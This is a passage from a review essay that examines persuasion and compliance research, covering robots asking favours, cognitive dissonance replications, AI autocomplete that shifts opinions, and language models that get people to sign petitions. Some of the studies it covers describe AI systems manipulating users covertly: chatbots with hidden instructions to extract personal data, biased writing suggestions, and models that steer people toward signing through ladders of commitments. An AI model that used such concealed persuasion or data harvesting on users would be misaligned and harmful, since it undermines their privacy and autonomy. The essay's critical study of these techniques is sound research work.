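Studies of people have not settled which explanation is right. In *Is the Door-in-the-Face a Concession?*, Feeley, Fico and colleagues (2017) examined whether larger concessions produce larger effects. Across three sets of 25, 12 and 9 existing comparisons, the size of the concession correlated with the size of the effect at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.68 respectively. They conclude that this supports reciprocity. But a bigger drop from the first request to the second also sharpens the contrast between them, so the correlations fit both the reciprocity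 and contrast explanations. Feeley's 2012 meta-analysis had favoured social responsibility.

### A robot asks for two years

Büttner and colleagues tried the technique with a humanoid robot in a pedestrian zone in Goslar, Germany. Two experimenters told passers-by they were from the university and invited them to test a voice interaction. They then left each person alone with the robot, which spoke from a script and reacted to "yes" and "no". The robot asked some people to help international students get to know German culture for two hours a week over two years. If they refused, it asked them to help at one two-hour event. It asked the others only about the single event.

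| Robot's requests | People | Accepted two years | Accepted one event | Refused everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, then one event | 53 | 13 | 9 | 31 |
| One event only | 49 | Not asked | 25 | 24 |

A quarter of the first group accepted the request that was supposed to be too large, compared with between 0% and 8% in the human experiments. The usual practice is to exclude these people, which makes the technique appear to have backfired badly. Of the remaining 40 people, 9 (22.5%) agreed to the single event, against 51% in the other group. Much of this gap comes from excluding 13 people from one group and none from the other, because anybody who would give the university two hours a week for two years would probably also give it one afternoon.

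Büttner and colleagues therefore prefer to count everyone who accepted either request, which gives 41.5% with the technique and 51% without it. The difference is not significant, and its confidence interval runs from a loss of about 29 points to a gain of about 10. The experiment found no sign that the technique worked, but it can't rule out a small benefit.

It is also weak evidence about reciprocity towards machines. Several people told the experimenters afterwards that they had said yes or no at random, just to test the speech recognition. They felt no obligation to keep a promise to the robot. Half the passers-by agreed to the plain request, which left less room for the technique to increase agreement. Some of them were graduates of the university that stood to benefit. The robot also introduced the single event as "another possibility", which hardly suggests a sacrifice. Büttner and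 colleagues had no human asker for comparison, so a person at the same stall might have done no better. They planned a second experiment with the original wording and a human control group.

Robots have had more success with other techniques. Büttner and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Liang in which a robot used foot-in-the-door to strong effect. We would expect this contrast if foot-in-the-door works through people's view of themselves and door-in-the-face works through what they owe the asker. But two experiments with different robots, requests and participants are too few to show that this is why the results differed.

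Studies of games show some reciprocity towards robots. Büttner and colleagues summarise work by Sandoval and colleagues in which people played the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate. People preferred to cooperate with a human, yet they reciprocated a robot's moves to a similar degree. Such games have visible payoffs for both players, so a robot that cooperates at least appears to give something up, whereas a robot that retreats from one request to another does not.

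### Favours from people and from machines

Unlike a concession, a favour gives the recipient something they did not have before. In Dennis Regan's 1971 experiment, the participant worked alongside a partner who was secretly part of the research team. The partner returned from a break with a soft drink for the participant and later asked them to buy raffle tickets. In another condition, the experimenter handed out the drinks, which helped separate the effect of feeling indebted to the partner from that of the good mood a free drink might produce. *Behaviour Change* (2015), a blog post about the study, attributes the extra compliance after the partner's favour to a feeling of obligation. People also complied somewhat more when the partner was pleasant, but that difference was not significant.

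If obligation matters more than liking, a chatbot could benefit from doing someone a favour without being likeable, but the person would have to feel that they owed it something. Later experiments with human givers have mostly used small gifts and modest requests. Coglode's *Reciprocity*, a page from a marketing site, cites a 2015 experiment by Jacob, Guéguen and Boulbry in which an unexpected small gift made people, especially women, more likely to answer a survey.

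In *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance*, Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999) studied how far people return favours because others will judge them and how far because they have internalised the norm. They did a small favour for some of the 166 students before making a request. People who have internalised the norm could return a chatbot's favour even when nobody is watching, whereas concern for reputation should fade when the giver is a program.

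*How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested whether 76 people would return a computer's favour. A computer first appeared to search the web for information each person needed, and returned either very useful or mediocre results. The person could then help a computer build a colour palette matched to human vision by comparing as many colours as they liked. Half did this on the same computer, and half on an identical one.

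After a computer gave them useful results, people who then worked for the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average, while those who switched to another made 5.9. The first group also spent longer on the task, 104 seconds against 60. The design is clever because both groups had received the same help and might have been equally pleased about it. Fogg and Nass report that the difference depended on whether the first computer had been useful, which suggests that people didn't lose interest simply because they had switched machines.

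Fogg and Nass report a *t* value (a measure of how far a difference exceeds random error) of 14.60 for the number of comparisons. With 19 people per group, that would put the group averages 4.7 standard deviations apart, which is hard to believe for a psychology experiment. They may have printed the square of the correct value by mistake. If so, the difference is about 1.2 standard deviations, still several times larger than a typical effect on attitudes. A result that large from a small experiment needs to be replicated.

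*I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues, 2012) tested whether psychology students in Utah would return a computer's favour. The students ranked items for survival in a desert, and the computer gave them either relevant facts or useless ones, such as the early sales history of the flashlight. It then asked them to rank colours by brightness for as long as they wished. Students who had received relevant facts did not rank more colours than the others by a statistically significant margin.

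This failure does not refute the original result, and whether people return a computer's favours is still an open question. Gerritsen and colleagues compared a helpful computer with an unhelpful one, and nobody switched machines, so they did not repeat the comparison that had produced 11.0 against 5.9. They also removed 7 of their 61 students for doing unusually many rankings, though some of those students may have been returning the favour. The remaining 54 varied so much that the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about six rankings either way, which is larger than the gap of about five that Fogg and Nass had found. The replication could therefore easily have missed an effect of the original size.

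A machine's generosity can also arouse suspicion. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a person or a robot offered cookies to people on a university campus, and in one condition the robot offered $2 as well. An experimenter controlled the robot from out of sight. The researchers concluded that people reject gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions. According to Büttner and colleagues, Sandoval and colleagues likewise found that people gave a robot less help with a later task if it had paid them for a small favour during a game. A useful search result is less likely to raise this suspicion because people expect computers to help, but for the same reason they may not think of it as a favour.

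### Trading confidences

People also reciprocate disclosure, often answering a personal story with one of their own. In *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000), a computer asked consumers for intimate information. Both reciprocity, in which the computer discloses something first, and the sequence of the exchange affected how much they revealed. In a second experiment, such exchanges also affected how people behaved in later interactions. A computer has no privacy to lose, so these findings suggest that the form of an exchange can matter even when only one side takes a risk.

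Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, gave language models hidden instructions to collect personal data. They built 12 chatbots by combining four sets of instructions with three models, and 502 people each talked to one chatbot about a topic of their choice. Participants learned the study's full purpose only afterwards. A program counted the items of personal information they had disclosed, from age and hobbies to health and income.

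Zhan and colleagues compared a sample of the conversations with the details participants had given the recruitment website, and confirmed 40 cases in which participants had lied to the chatbot. The last column of this table breaks those cases down by the four kinds of chatbot.

| Chatbot | Instructions | Personal data obtained | Confirmed cases of false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chat normally | Least | 3 |
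| Direct | Ask openly for personal data | Most | 16 |
| User-benefit | Help with the user's question, then ask | Most | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Help, show empathy, tell relatable stories, promise confidentiality, then ask | In between | 4 |

Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the most effective strategy on balance, although the reciprocal chatbots collected significantly less data than the direct and user-benefit ones. Users reported giving the reciprocal chatbots false data about as rarely as they did the benign chatbots, trusted them about as much, and never described feeling uncomfortable. With the direct chatbots, users expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations, and one said it was like an interrogation. The reciprocal chatbot may well be the best choice for somebody who wants accurate data and no complaints. However, Zhan and colleagues do not report how many true items each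 kind of chatbot obtained, so we can't tell whether the reciprocal chatbots collected as much true data as the direct and user-benefit ones.

The benign chatbots are also a poor baseline for compliance, because they seldom asked for personal data. Much of the difference between them and the other chatbots may be due to people answering questions when asked. The direct chatbot comes closer to making a plain request, and adding the social strategy to that request reduced how much information people gave.

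The user-benefit chatbot is the closest parallel to Regan's soft drink, because it did something useful before it asked. It obtained no more than the direct chatbot did. However, the direct chatbots also helped before asking in 54% of their conversations, without being instructed to, so the two conditions overlapped too much for a fair test of favours.

The conversational format did make a clear difference. Zhan and colleagues gave another group a form that asked for personal data in return for a more personalised chat, and 24% of that group disclosed any, compared with more than 90% of the people who talked to a data-collecting chatbot. Even when people don't feel they owe a chatbot anything, it has an advantage over a form, because a form lists all its questions at once and makes them easy to skip, while a chatbot asks them one at a time during a conversation the person wants to continue.

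The reciprocal instructions combined empathy, reassurance and storytelling, so the experiment can't show which of them made users comfortable. The stories were also about other people's experiences, so they only loosely match the disclosures in Moon's experiment. A few users called the stories inauthentic or unnecessary, but nobody complained about the supportive tone. Users may therefore have felt comfortable more because of the chatbot's kind manner than because of any exchange of personal disclosures.

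## Writing or saying what one does not believe

In an induced-compliance experiment, social psychologists lead people to write or say something they don't believe, then check whether their view has changed. The outcome is an attitude, whereas the experiments on sequences of requests counted how many people said yes. Induced compliance is relevant to AI because writing assistants now suggest sentences that people had not planned to write.

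### Cognitive dissonance

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict, and that they try to remove the conflict. He called this state cognitive dissonance. Suppose a student thinks tuition fees are too high but has just written to the university in favour of raising them. She can't take the letter back, so the easiest way to feel better may be to decide that higher fees have some merit.

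Festinger and two colleagues had presented the idea a year earlier in *When Prophecy Fails*, a book about a small UFO group near Chicago. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, the group reacted to the failed prediction by believing more firmly and looking harder for converts. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) argues from newly unsealed archives that the group had already been recruiting actively before the date, and that afterwards Martin recanted and her followers dispersed. Kelly also reports that Henry Riecken, one of the book's authors, posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events. The book is therefore poor evidence for dissonance, and the evidence for the theory has to come from experiments.

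Festinger and James Carlsmith ran the most famous experiment of this kind in 1959. Participants did a boring task, and the experimenters then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was interesting (Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, *Cognitive Dissonance*). Those paid $1 were more likely to say afterwards that the task had been interesting, while those paid $20 did not change their attitudes. Psychologists at the time expected larger rewards to produce more change. Festinger argued that people paid $20 had a good enough reason to lie and so had no conflict to resolve, whereas people paid $1 lacked such a reason.

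Later researchers varied choice instead of money, because an order can serve as an excuse just as $20 can. This led to the theory's most characteristic prediction, that people who argue against their own view should change it more when they feel free to refuse. The prediction separates dissonance from the simpler explanation that people change their minds just because they have thought of good arguments for the other side. If that explanation were right, they should change as much when ordered to argue as when they choose to.

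In 1983 Croyle and Cooper tested the prediction with 30 students who opposed an alcohol ban on their campus. Ten were told they could decline and wrote in favour of the ban, ten were instructed to write in favour, and ten freely wrote against it. The students who had freely argued for the ban changed their attitudes the most, with an effect size of *d* = 2.40. If that figure is accurate, about 99% of them moved further towards the ban than the median student in the other groups. An effect that large is hard to believe, and with only ten students per group, the confidence interval was wide (1.40 to 3.37).

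### The replication in 39 laboratories

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a modified version of this experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Outside experts approved the design, analysis and exclusion rules before data collection began.

Most of the students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees, though two laboratories used harder exams and 6 a.m. classes instead. A committee supposedly had enough arguments against the rise and now needed some in favour. In one group, the experimenter told students that taking part was "completely up to you", asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. In another, the experimenter told them to begin. A third group also heard that they could refuse, but they suggested other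 policies for future committees to look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to type three short paragraphs and then rated the fee rise from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). In 37 of the laboratories, students had already rated it in a survey at least a week earlier.

Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who had guessed the study's purpose or did not plan to be at the same university the following year, along with a few others. This left 3,822 people in the analysis of final ratings and 2,724 in the analysis of change since the earlier survey.

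| What students did | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Final support for the policy (1–9) | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy by choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies by choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Contrary to the signature prediction, students who had argued by choice and those who had argued on instruction ended up with almost the same attitudes (*d* = −0.03, confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). The two groups' attitudes had also changed by similar amounts since the earlier survey (difference 0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.11). Earlier meta-analyses had put the average effect in induced-compliance studies at 0.51 and 0.81, far above the top of either interval.

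Students who argued for the policy by choice ended up more favourable to it than those who wrote about other policies (*d* = 0.26), and their views had changed more since the earlier survey (*d* = 0.31). Students who wrote about something else also became somewhat more favourable, and allowing for that, the essay added about half a point out of nine. The average final rating was still close to "strongly disagree".

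Vaidis and colleagues also addressed a flaw that may have produced false positives in earlier experiments. Researchers used to exclude people who refused to write the essay or who argued for their own side, sometimes about a fifth of a group. This creates the same kind of bias as in the bank chatbot experiment. Refusing is easier for people who have just been told they may, so the choice group loses more of its firmest opponents and seems to change more. In their main analysis, Vaidis and colleagues kept the students who refused or argued for their own side. Excluding them removed 11% of the choice group and 6% of the instructed group, but choice still made no significant difference.

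The students' feelings give dissonance theory some support. Those who chose to argue for the policy felt more conflicted while writing than those who wrote about other policies (2.6 against 1.9 on a five-point scale), and those who were instructed to argue for it felt just as conflicted. But among those who chose, the more conflicted students had less favourable attitudes to the policy, whereas they should have changed most if conflict drove the change in attitude. Perhaps the students who disliked the policy most found the essay hardest to write and were also the hardest to persuade. Students who had already become more favourable to the policy may also have remembered less discomfort, since they rated their feelings only after giving their opinion.

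The effect of the essay itself has at least three possible causes. Students who argued for higher fees contradicted themselves, but they also spent several minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees, and students who wrote about other policies did neither. Psychologists call the second process self-persuasion, and it requires no discomfort. Self-perception, in which people infer their opinions from what they have written, could also explain the effect. Vaidis and colleagues argue that the students' discomfort counts against self-perception, but discomfort could accompany a change in attitude without causing it.

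### The dispute over choice

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, two psychologists who work on dissonance, objected that the experiment had no group that felt unfree. Students who were told to write rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44, near the middle of the scale. If that was enough freedom to produce dissonance, both groups should have changed their attitudes, and both did. Other critics added that consent forms now emphasise that taking part is voluntary, and that people are used to making choices all day, such as whether to accept cookies on a website. Participants may therefore feel free to refuse even when the experimenter says nothing about choice.

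Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They looked at 61 earlier studies that reported how free people felt. In nine of them, the low-choice group felt freer than the replication's low-choice group, yet the original researchers still interpreted their results as support for dissonance.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because Sleegers and colleagues also argue that the older literature is unreliable. In the 104 induced-compliance studies they reviewed, the median number of people per condition was 13.5, and none was preregistered. A study would need 86 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology, and none had that many. We can't learn much from nine experiments in this literature about whether the effect still occurs when everyone feels fairly free.

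The size of the difference in felt freedom is a better argument for the replication. Telling students that they could refuse raised their ratings by two points on a nine-point scale (*d* = 0.77). If attitude change grows steadily with felt freedom, a difference that large should have had some effect. To explain why it had none, the critics must assume a threshold below 4.44, above which extra freedom adds nothing. Some theorists have proposed such an all-or-nothing relationship, but researchers do not agree on it.

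*From the illusion of choice to actual control* (Pauer, Linne and Erb, 2024) reanalysed the data using each student's own rating of freedom instead of the assigned group. It found that students who argued for the policy changed their attitudes only if they reported high freedom of choice, as the original theory predicts. But Sleegers and colleagues point out that this analysis assumes a steady relationship between freedom and attitude change, which does not fit the idea of a threshold. The two main criticisms of the replication therefore support each other less than they appear to.

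The reanalysis also loses the benefit of random assignment. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students with strong views may have both felt less free and changed less. The change in opinion could also have caused the feeling of freedom, since students rated their freedom after giving their opinion. A student who had warmed to the fee rise might look back on the essay as something she had chosen to write. Among students who wrote about other policies, those who felt freer became less favourable to the fee rise, which dissonance theory does not explain.

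QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reposted column in which the Harmon-Joneses restate their case, cites a second reanalysis that also linked felt choice to attitude change. They also argue that Croyle and Cooper's 1983 study was a poor one to replicate, because only one of the article's two experiments showed the predicted change. This is a fair criticism, but it also suggests that the effect was fragile from the start. The critics had also blamed other features of the replication, including the pandemic and a short unrelated task before the essay. Sleegers and colleagues answer that if a short task could remove the effect, dissonance would hardly ever occur in daily life, because people have nearly always just been doing something else.

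People who feel truly forced to write an essay may change their minds less than people who feel they have a choice, but no large preregistered experiment has shown this. There is much better evidence that arguing for a position moves people slightly towards it, whether or not anyone reminds them that they can refuse.

### When an AI supplies the words

In the essay experiments, researchers assigned students a side to argue, and the students wrote all the words themselves. People using an AI writing assistant choose their own side, but the software suggests some of the words. They are never asked to agree to anything, and they can ignore a suggestion by continuing to type.

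Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, tested whether an AI assistant's writing suggestions influence opinions. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that the researchers asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that was biased for or against social media. These people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they shared the assistant's opinion, which suggests that they had not merely accepted convenient sentences.

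Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. A control group wrote without help. Another group saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed and could add them to the essay by pressing the tab key. The suggestions came from the language model GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list, then wrote without autocomplete.

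On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group did. The fixed list had a weaker effect. About 30% of the autocomplete group accepted none of the suggested words, but their views shifted too. They were not a random sample, but because they chose to reject the suggestions, we would if anything expect them to disagree with the autocomplete more than the others did, which makes their shift more striking.

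In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. The opinions of people who saw the suggestions shifted towards the position they favoured, while the control group's opinions did not change. The effect therefore extends beyond standardised testing, a subject on which many people may have no firm opinion.

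Half a point is an eighth of the length of a five-point scale, while the half-point that Vaidis and colleagues found is a sixteenth of the length of their scale. This does not show that an AI's words are twice as powerful as people's own, because the students in the replication almost all opposed a measure that would have cost them money, and few people have so much at stake in standardised testing.

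Most people who saw the biased suggestions described the assistant as reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. They expected the warnings to help because similar ones had worked against misinformation, but neither reduced the shift. With about 1,100 people divided between several groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but a general notice that an assistant may be biased is clearly not a reliable safeguard.

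The experiments show that biased suggestions can change opinions, at least when people answer a survey straight after writing. They do not show whether a machine does this better or worse than a person would, because no human co-author offered the same phrases for comparison. The researchers deliberately made the bias strong. Most companies say that their autocomplete tools avoid overt political content, though any assistant has to offer some arguments and examples rather than others. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may write more convincing suggestions.

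### Why the suggestions might change minds

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the cause. She named dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning, in which writing makes one side's arguments come to mind more easily, as possibilities. People may also change their minds simply because they have read new arguments. Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first idea offered and adjust too little.

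Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked more closely at how people write with a biased assistant. They asked 19 people to write about social media with one, then interviewed them while playing back a recording of the session. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 writing sessions. The assistant typically made a suggestion after the writer had paused for two seconds, often before the writer had worked out what to say. Writers then stopped searching their memory for ideas, read the suggestion, judged whether they agreed, and often built on it. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing". The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, and they did not notice the assistant's influence.

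Reading new arguments could explain why people who accepted none of the suggested words still changed their opinions. However, if reading were enough, the fixed list should have worked as well as autocomplete, and it did not. The comparison is imperfect, because people saw the list once, before they began writing, while suggestions kept appearing and continued their own sentences. People may have paid more attention to the suggestions.

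Anchoring fits the interviews, where a suggestion often gave writers their starting point. But seeing the AI's arguments first is not enough to explain the effect, because people who read the fixed list saw them even earlier and their opinions moved less. It may matter more that a suggestion arrives just when the writer needs something to say.

Self-persuasion is a possible explanation even though the assistant does much of the thinking. The writers in Bhat and colleagues' study developed the suggested ideas further and may have supplied reasons of their own. Even people who never pressed the tab key to accept a suggestion could have done so. Consistent with this, topics the assistant had raised tended to appear in the finished essays even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for the text that writers had accepted directly. Self-persuasion would also help explain why the warnings failed. A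 warning is meant to make people distrust the assistant, but by the end of the essay they may think of its arguments as their own.

Of these explanations, self-persuasion fits the evidence best, but the support is indirect. Bhat and colleagues traced ideas from the suggestions into essays but did not test whether people who developed a suggestion further also changed their opinions more. The logs may also make the assistant seem more influential than it was, because it based its suggestions on what people had already typed. A writer who was about to discuss loneliness would probably have received a suggestion about loneliness. A better test would randomly assign people to read suggestions without writing, accept them word for word, or develop them in their own words. If self-persuasion is the cause, the last group should change their opinions most.

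Dissonance theory in its full form fits less well. It requires people to sense that what they wrote conflicts with what they believe, but most of these writers thought the assistant was balanced and had not influenced them. The researchers would need to measure discomfort during writing to rule dissonance out. The autocomplete experiments also can't show whether a feeling of free choice is necessary, because everyone was free to ignore the suggestions. If the replication by Vaidis and colleagues applies here, that feeling isn't necessary, and an employee whose company requires her to use a biased assistant may be influenced as much as someone who chose to use it.

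Only one part of the theory seems necessary to explain the results, the idea that what people write can change what they think. Self-perception and self-persuasion include that idea too. Even this part may not be necessary for the 30% who accepted no suggested words. The suggestions may still have changed what they wrote, and their essays may then have changed their opinions. But if they would have written the same essays anyway, reading the suggestions must have been enough to change their opinions.

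## Leading people through promises to an action

The essay and autocomplete experiments measured what people thought afterwards. Campaigners and fundraisers usually want people to do something, such as vote, sign or donate, and they often ask for a promise first. In commitment escalation, the asker gets a series of increasingly specific promises from a person before making the final request. Researchers have tested parts of this method with human askers, who asked voters for a pledge or described them as the kind of people who vote.

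### Pledging to vote

Costa, Schaffner and Prevost (2018), in *Walking the walk?*, report two field experiments from the 2016 American elections. Organisers from an environmental campaign approached people, mostly students, on campuses in Pennsylvania before the primary and in Colorado before the general election. During randomly chosen shifts, they asked people to sign a pledge to vote. During the other shifts, they asked people to sign a card requesting a reminder about the election. Everyone who signed either card later received a reminder by post, but only the pledgers' reminder mentioned a pledge. The researchers then checked official records to see who had voted.

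In Colorado, 66.2% of the pledgers voted, compared with 62.6% of those who signed the reminder card. Among people in Pennsylvania who were able to vote in the primary, the figures were 39.1% and 34.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Pooling both experiments gives a gain of 3.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1 to 6.4 points.

This gain is small compared with the average foot-in-the-door effect, but the test was demanding. People in the comparison group had also agreed to something small, so the gain reflects only what a promise adds to a signature. Voting also took place days or weeks later, with no organiser watching.

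The analysis covers only people who signed a card. If some reluctant voters would sign up for a reminder but not make a pledge, the pledge group would already be more likely to vote. There is little sign of this, since about 70% of the Pennsylvania shifts asked for pledges and those shifts produced 71% of the signatures. The Pennsylvania estimate is fragile, though, because it falls from 4.5 to 2.4 points after adjusting for which organiser recruited each person, while the Colorado estimate hardly changes. Neither experiment can separate the effect of making a promise from the effect of a letter reminding people of it.

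Pledging seemed to help most among people with no record of voting, whose turnout rose by 5.6 points. Costa and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that people who have not yet formed a view of themselves as voters learn more about themselves from pledging. Burger and Guadagno's letter-signing experiment suggests the opposite, since only students with a clear idea of who they were showed a foot-in-the-door effect. A simpler explanation for the turnout result is that regular voters would have voted anyway.

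People can also escape a promise by forgetting it. Costa and colleagues cite a study of school pupils who had pledged sexual abstinence. Of those who broke the pledge, 82% denied ever having made it.

### Calling someone a voter

An identity label describes an action as part of who someone is. Bryan, Walton, Rogers and Dweck reported in 2011 that using such a label increased voter turnout. They gave people a ten-question survey that asked either how important it was "to be a voter" in the coming election or how important it was "to vote". In California, 95.5% of those asked about being a voter voted, compared with 81.8% of those asked about voting. In New Jersey, the figures were 89.9% and 79.0%.

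The samples were small, with 88 people in California and 214 in New Jersey. The California percentages are consistent with 42 of 44 people voting in one group and 36 of 44 in the other, a difference of six people. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 27 percentage points.

In *A field experiment shows that subtle linguistic cues might not affect voter behavior*, Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) put the same questions to 4,468 registered voters by telephone before primary elections in three states. Turnout was 30.1% with the noun and 31.1% with the verb. The confidence interval for the noun's effect runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.8, which excludes anything close to the original result. People who heard the noun did answer seven of the ten questions about voting more favourably, so it is unlikely that they missed the wording.

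The original team objected that being "a voter" motivates people only when an election matters to them, and few people care about a primary. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, added that researchers who repeat a study can mistakenly produce a null result through the choices they make. *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues* (2020) reports a further experiment, designed to address the objection about context, that again found no effect. The label may still work in settings nobody has retested, but the original experiments probably found large effects because their samples were small.

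### Language models and real petitions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with a language model could lead people to sign real petitions. They recruited UK adults through a website that pays people to take part in research. The petitions came from organisations such as the Woodland Trust, Liberty and Save the Children, and covered topics from protecting trees to facial recognition. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and press the button. They could stop at any point.

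In the first of two preregistered experiments, with 8,000 people, a persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. It had less effect on acts that took more money or effort. People gave the organisation about 8p more of their study bonus, and they made 2.3 more clicks, out of a possible 100, in a task that raised money. The result for clicks depended on a single petition about child poverty.

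The second experiment, in March 2026, compared eight persuasion strategies. Each of its 9,950 participants talked to GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 1,000 people received each strategy, and a control group of about 2,000 had a neutral conversation on a topic such as recycling or antibiotics. All participants rated their support for a petition before the conversation and could sign it at the end.

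The researchers told every persuading model to get the person to sign without revealing that aim, then added a strategy. For commitment escalation, the model was to draw out increasingly strong spoken commitments. It would begin with values the person shared with the campaign, move on to what they intended to do, and finish with an explicit pledge, so that signing would look like the only response consistent with what they had already said. Two other strategies resemble methods that researchers had tested on voters. One used identity labels, presenting the person as someone who acts on their values. The other asked people to form an if-then plan, stating when, where and how they would act. Costa and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Nickerson and Rogers in which asking people for such a plan raised turnout more than asking only whether they would vote.

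The remaining strategies appealed to emotion, to the regret people might feel if they did nothing, to facts about the issue, or to facts about what one person's action achieves. A final version described all seven strategies to the model and let it choose among them.

The conversations raised signing by an average of 19.7 points across the eight strategies. The researchers kept people in the analysis regardless of how they responded to the model, even if they refused to make the smaller promises, so the result avoids the error that weakened the bank chatbot experiment. Only about 4% of the participants who started dropped out or failed an attention check.

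### What the ladder of promises adds

To tell whether the ladder did better than the other strategies, we need to know how much the signing rates of two groups of 1,000 could differ by chance. If both groups have the same true signing rate *p*, the standard error of the difference is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/1,000), or 2.2 percentage points if half of them sign and 1.8 points if a fifth do. A difference is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so the gap must be about 4 points.

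| Strategy | Gain in signing over the neutral conversation | Difference from commitment escalation |
|---|---|---|
| All strategies combined | 23.7 pp | +3.1 pp |
| If-then plans | 21.2 pp | +0.6 pp |
| Commitment escalation | 20.6 pp | |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 pp | −4.4 pp |

By this standard, the experiment cannot distinguish commitment escalation from if-then plans or the combined strategy, and commitment escalation's lead over facts about the issue is borderline. Eight strategies give 28 pairwise comparisons, so one or two would probably exceed 4 points by chance even if every strategy worked equally well. A cautious threshold that accounts for all 28 is about 6 or 7 points, and only the 7.5-point gap between the combined strategy and facts clearly exceeds it. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that the eight strategies were not all equally effective (p = 0.002), but that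 test does not show that commitment escalation was better than the others. It was only about 1 point better than the average of the other seven.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a conversation with a persuasive model gets people to sign, but it does little to show that promises are the reason. Unlike people who chatted about recycling, those in the commitment group also spent several minutes thinking about the cause, heard a case for it and talked with a model that kept steering them towards the petition. The same was true of people in the other seven groups, who signed almost as often. To isolate the effect of the promises, researchers would need a group in which the same model discussed the petition and asked for a signature without ever asking for a smaller promise.

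The groups may have been too alike, because a model told to appeal to emotion might also have asked for promises. The participants' ratings suggest that this is only part of the explanation. After the conversation, they rated how strongly they had experienced each of the seven processes the strategies targeted, and each single strategy generally scored highest on the process it targeted. People in the commitment group seem to have noticed the series of promises, but it made little difference to how many signed.

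The procedure may also have hidden some of the ladder's effect. Everyone, including the control group, stated their support for the petition just before deciding whether to sign. Stating support is itself a small commitment, so the comparison measures what the ladder adds for people who have already made one.

### Signing and changing one's mind

The conversations also made people more favourable to the petitions, by 0.15 standard deviations on average. But the strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.18 across the eight strategies and 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment. Neither was significantly different from zero.

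These correlations are weaker evidence than they might seem. With only eight data points, the confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship is still possible. The gains in signing differed by at most 7.5 points, and each had a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so random error could have hidden a real pattern. The correlations also compare groups rather than individuals, so the people who signed could still be the ones who had changed their minds.

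The results for factual arguments are better evidence. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures. In the first, factual instructions increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions, but the gains in signing were similar, at 12 and 13 points respectively. In both experiments, groups that reported learning more changed their attitudes more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but did not sign more.

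Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the conversations persuaded some people and mobilised others. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. A Woodland Trust supporter, for example, already believes that trees deserve protection and needs only a reason to sign now. This would also explain why a series of commitments that starts from shared values gets signatures without being unusually good at changing opinions, because it begins with people who already agree.

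The participants were paid to stay in the conversation, and signing a petition takes little effort. A campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot for several minutes, and these experiments don't show how many would.

### A model against professional fundraisers

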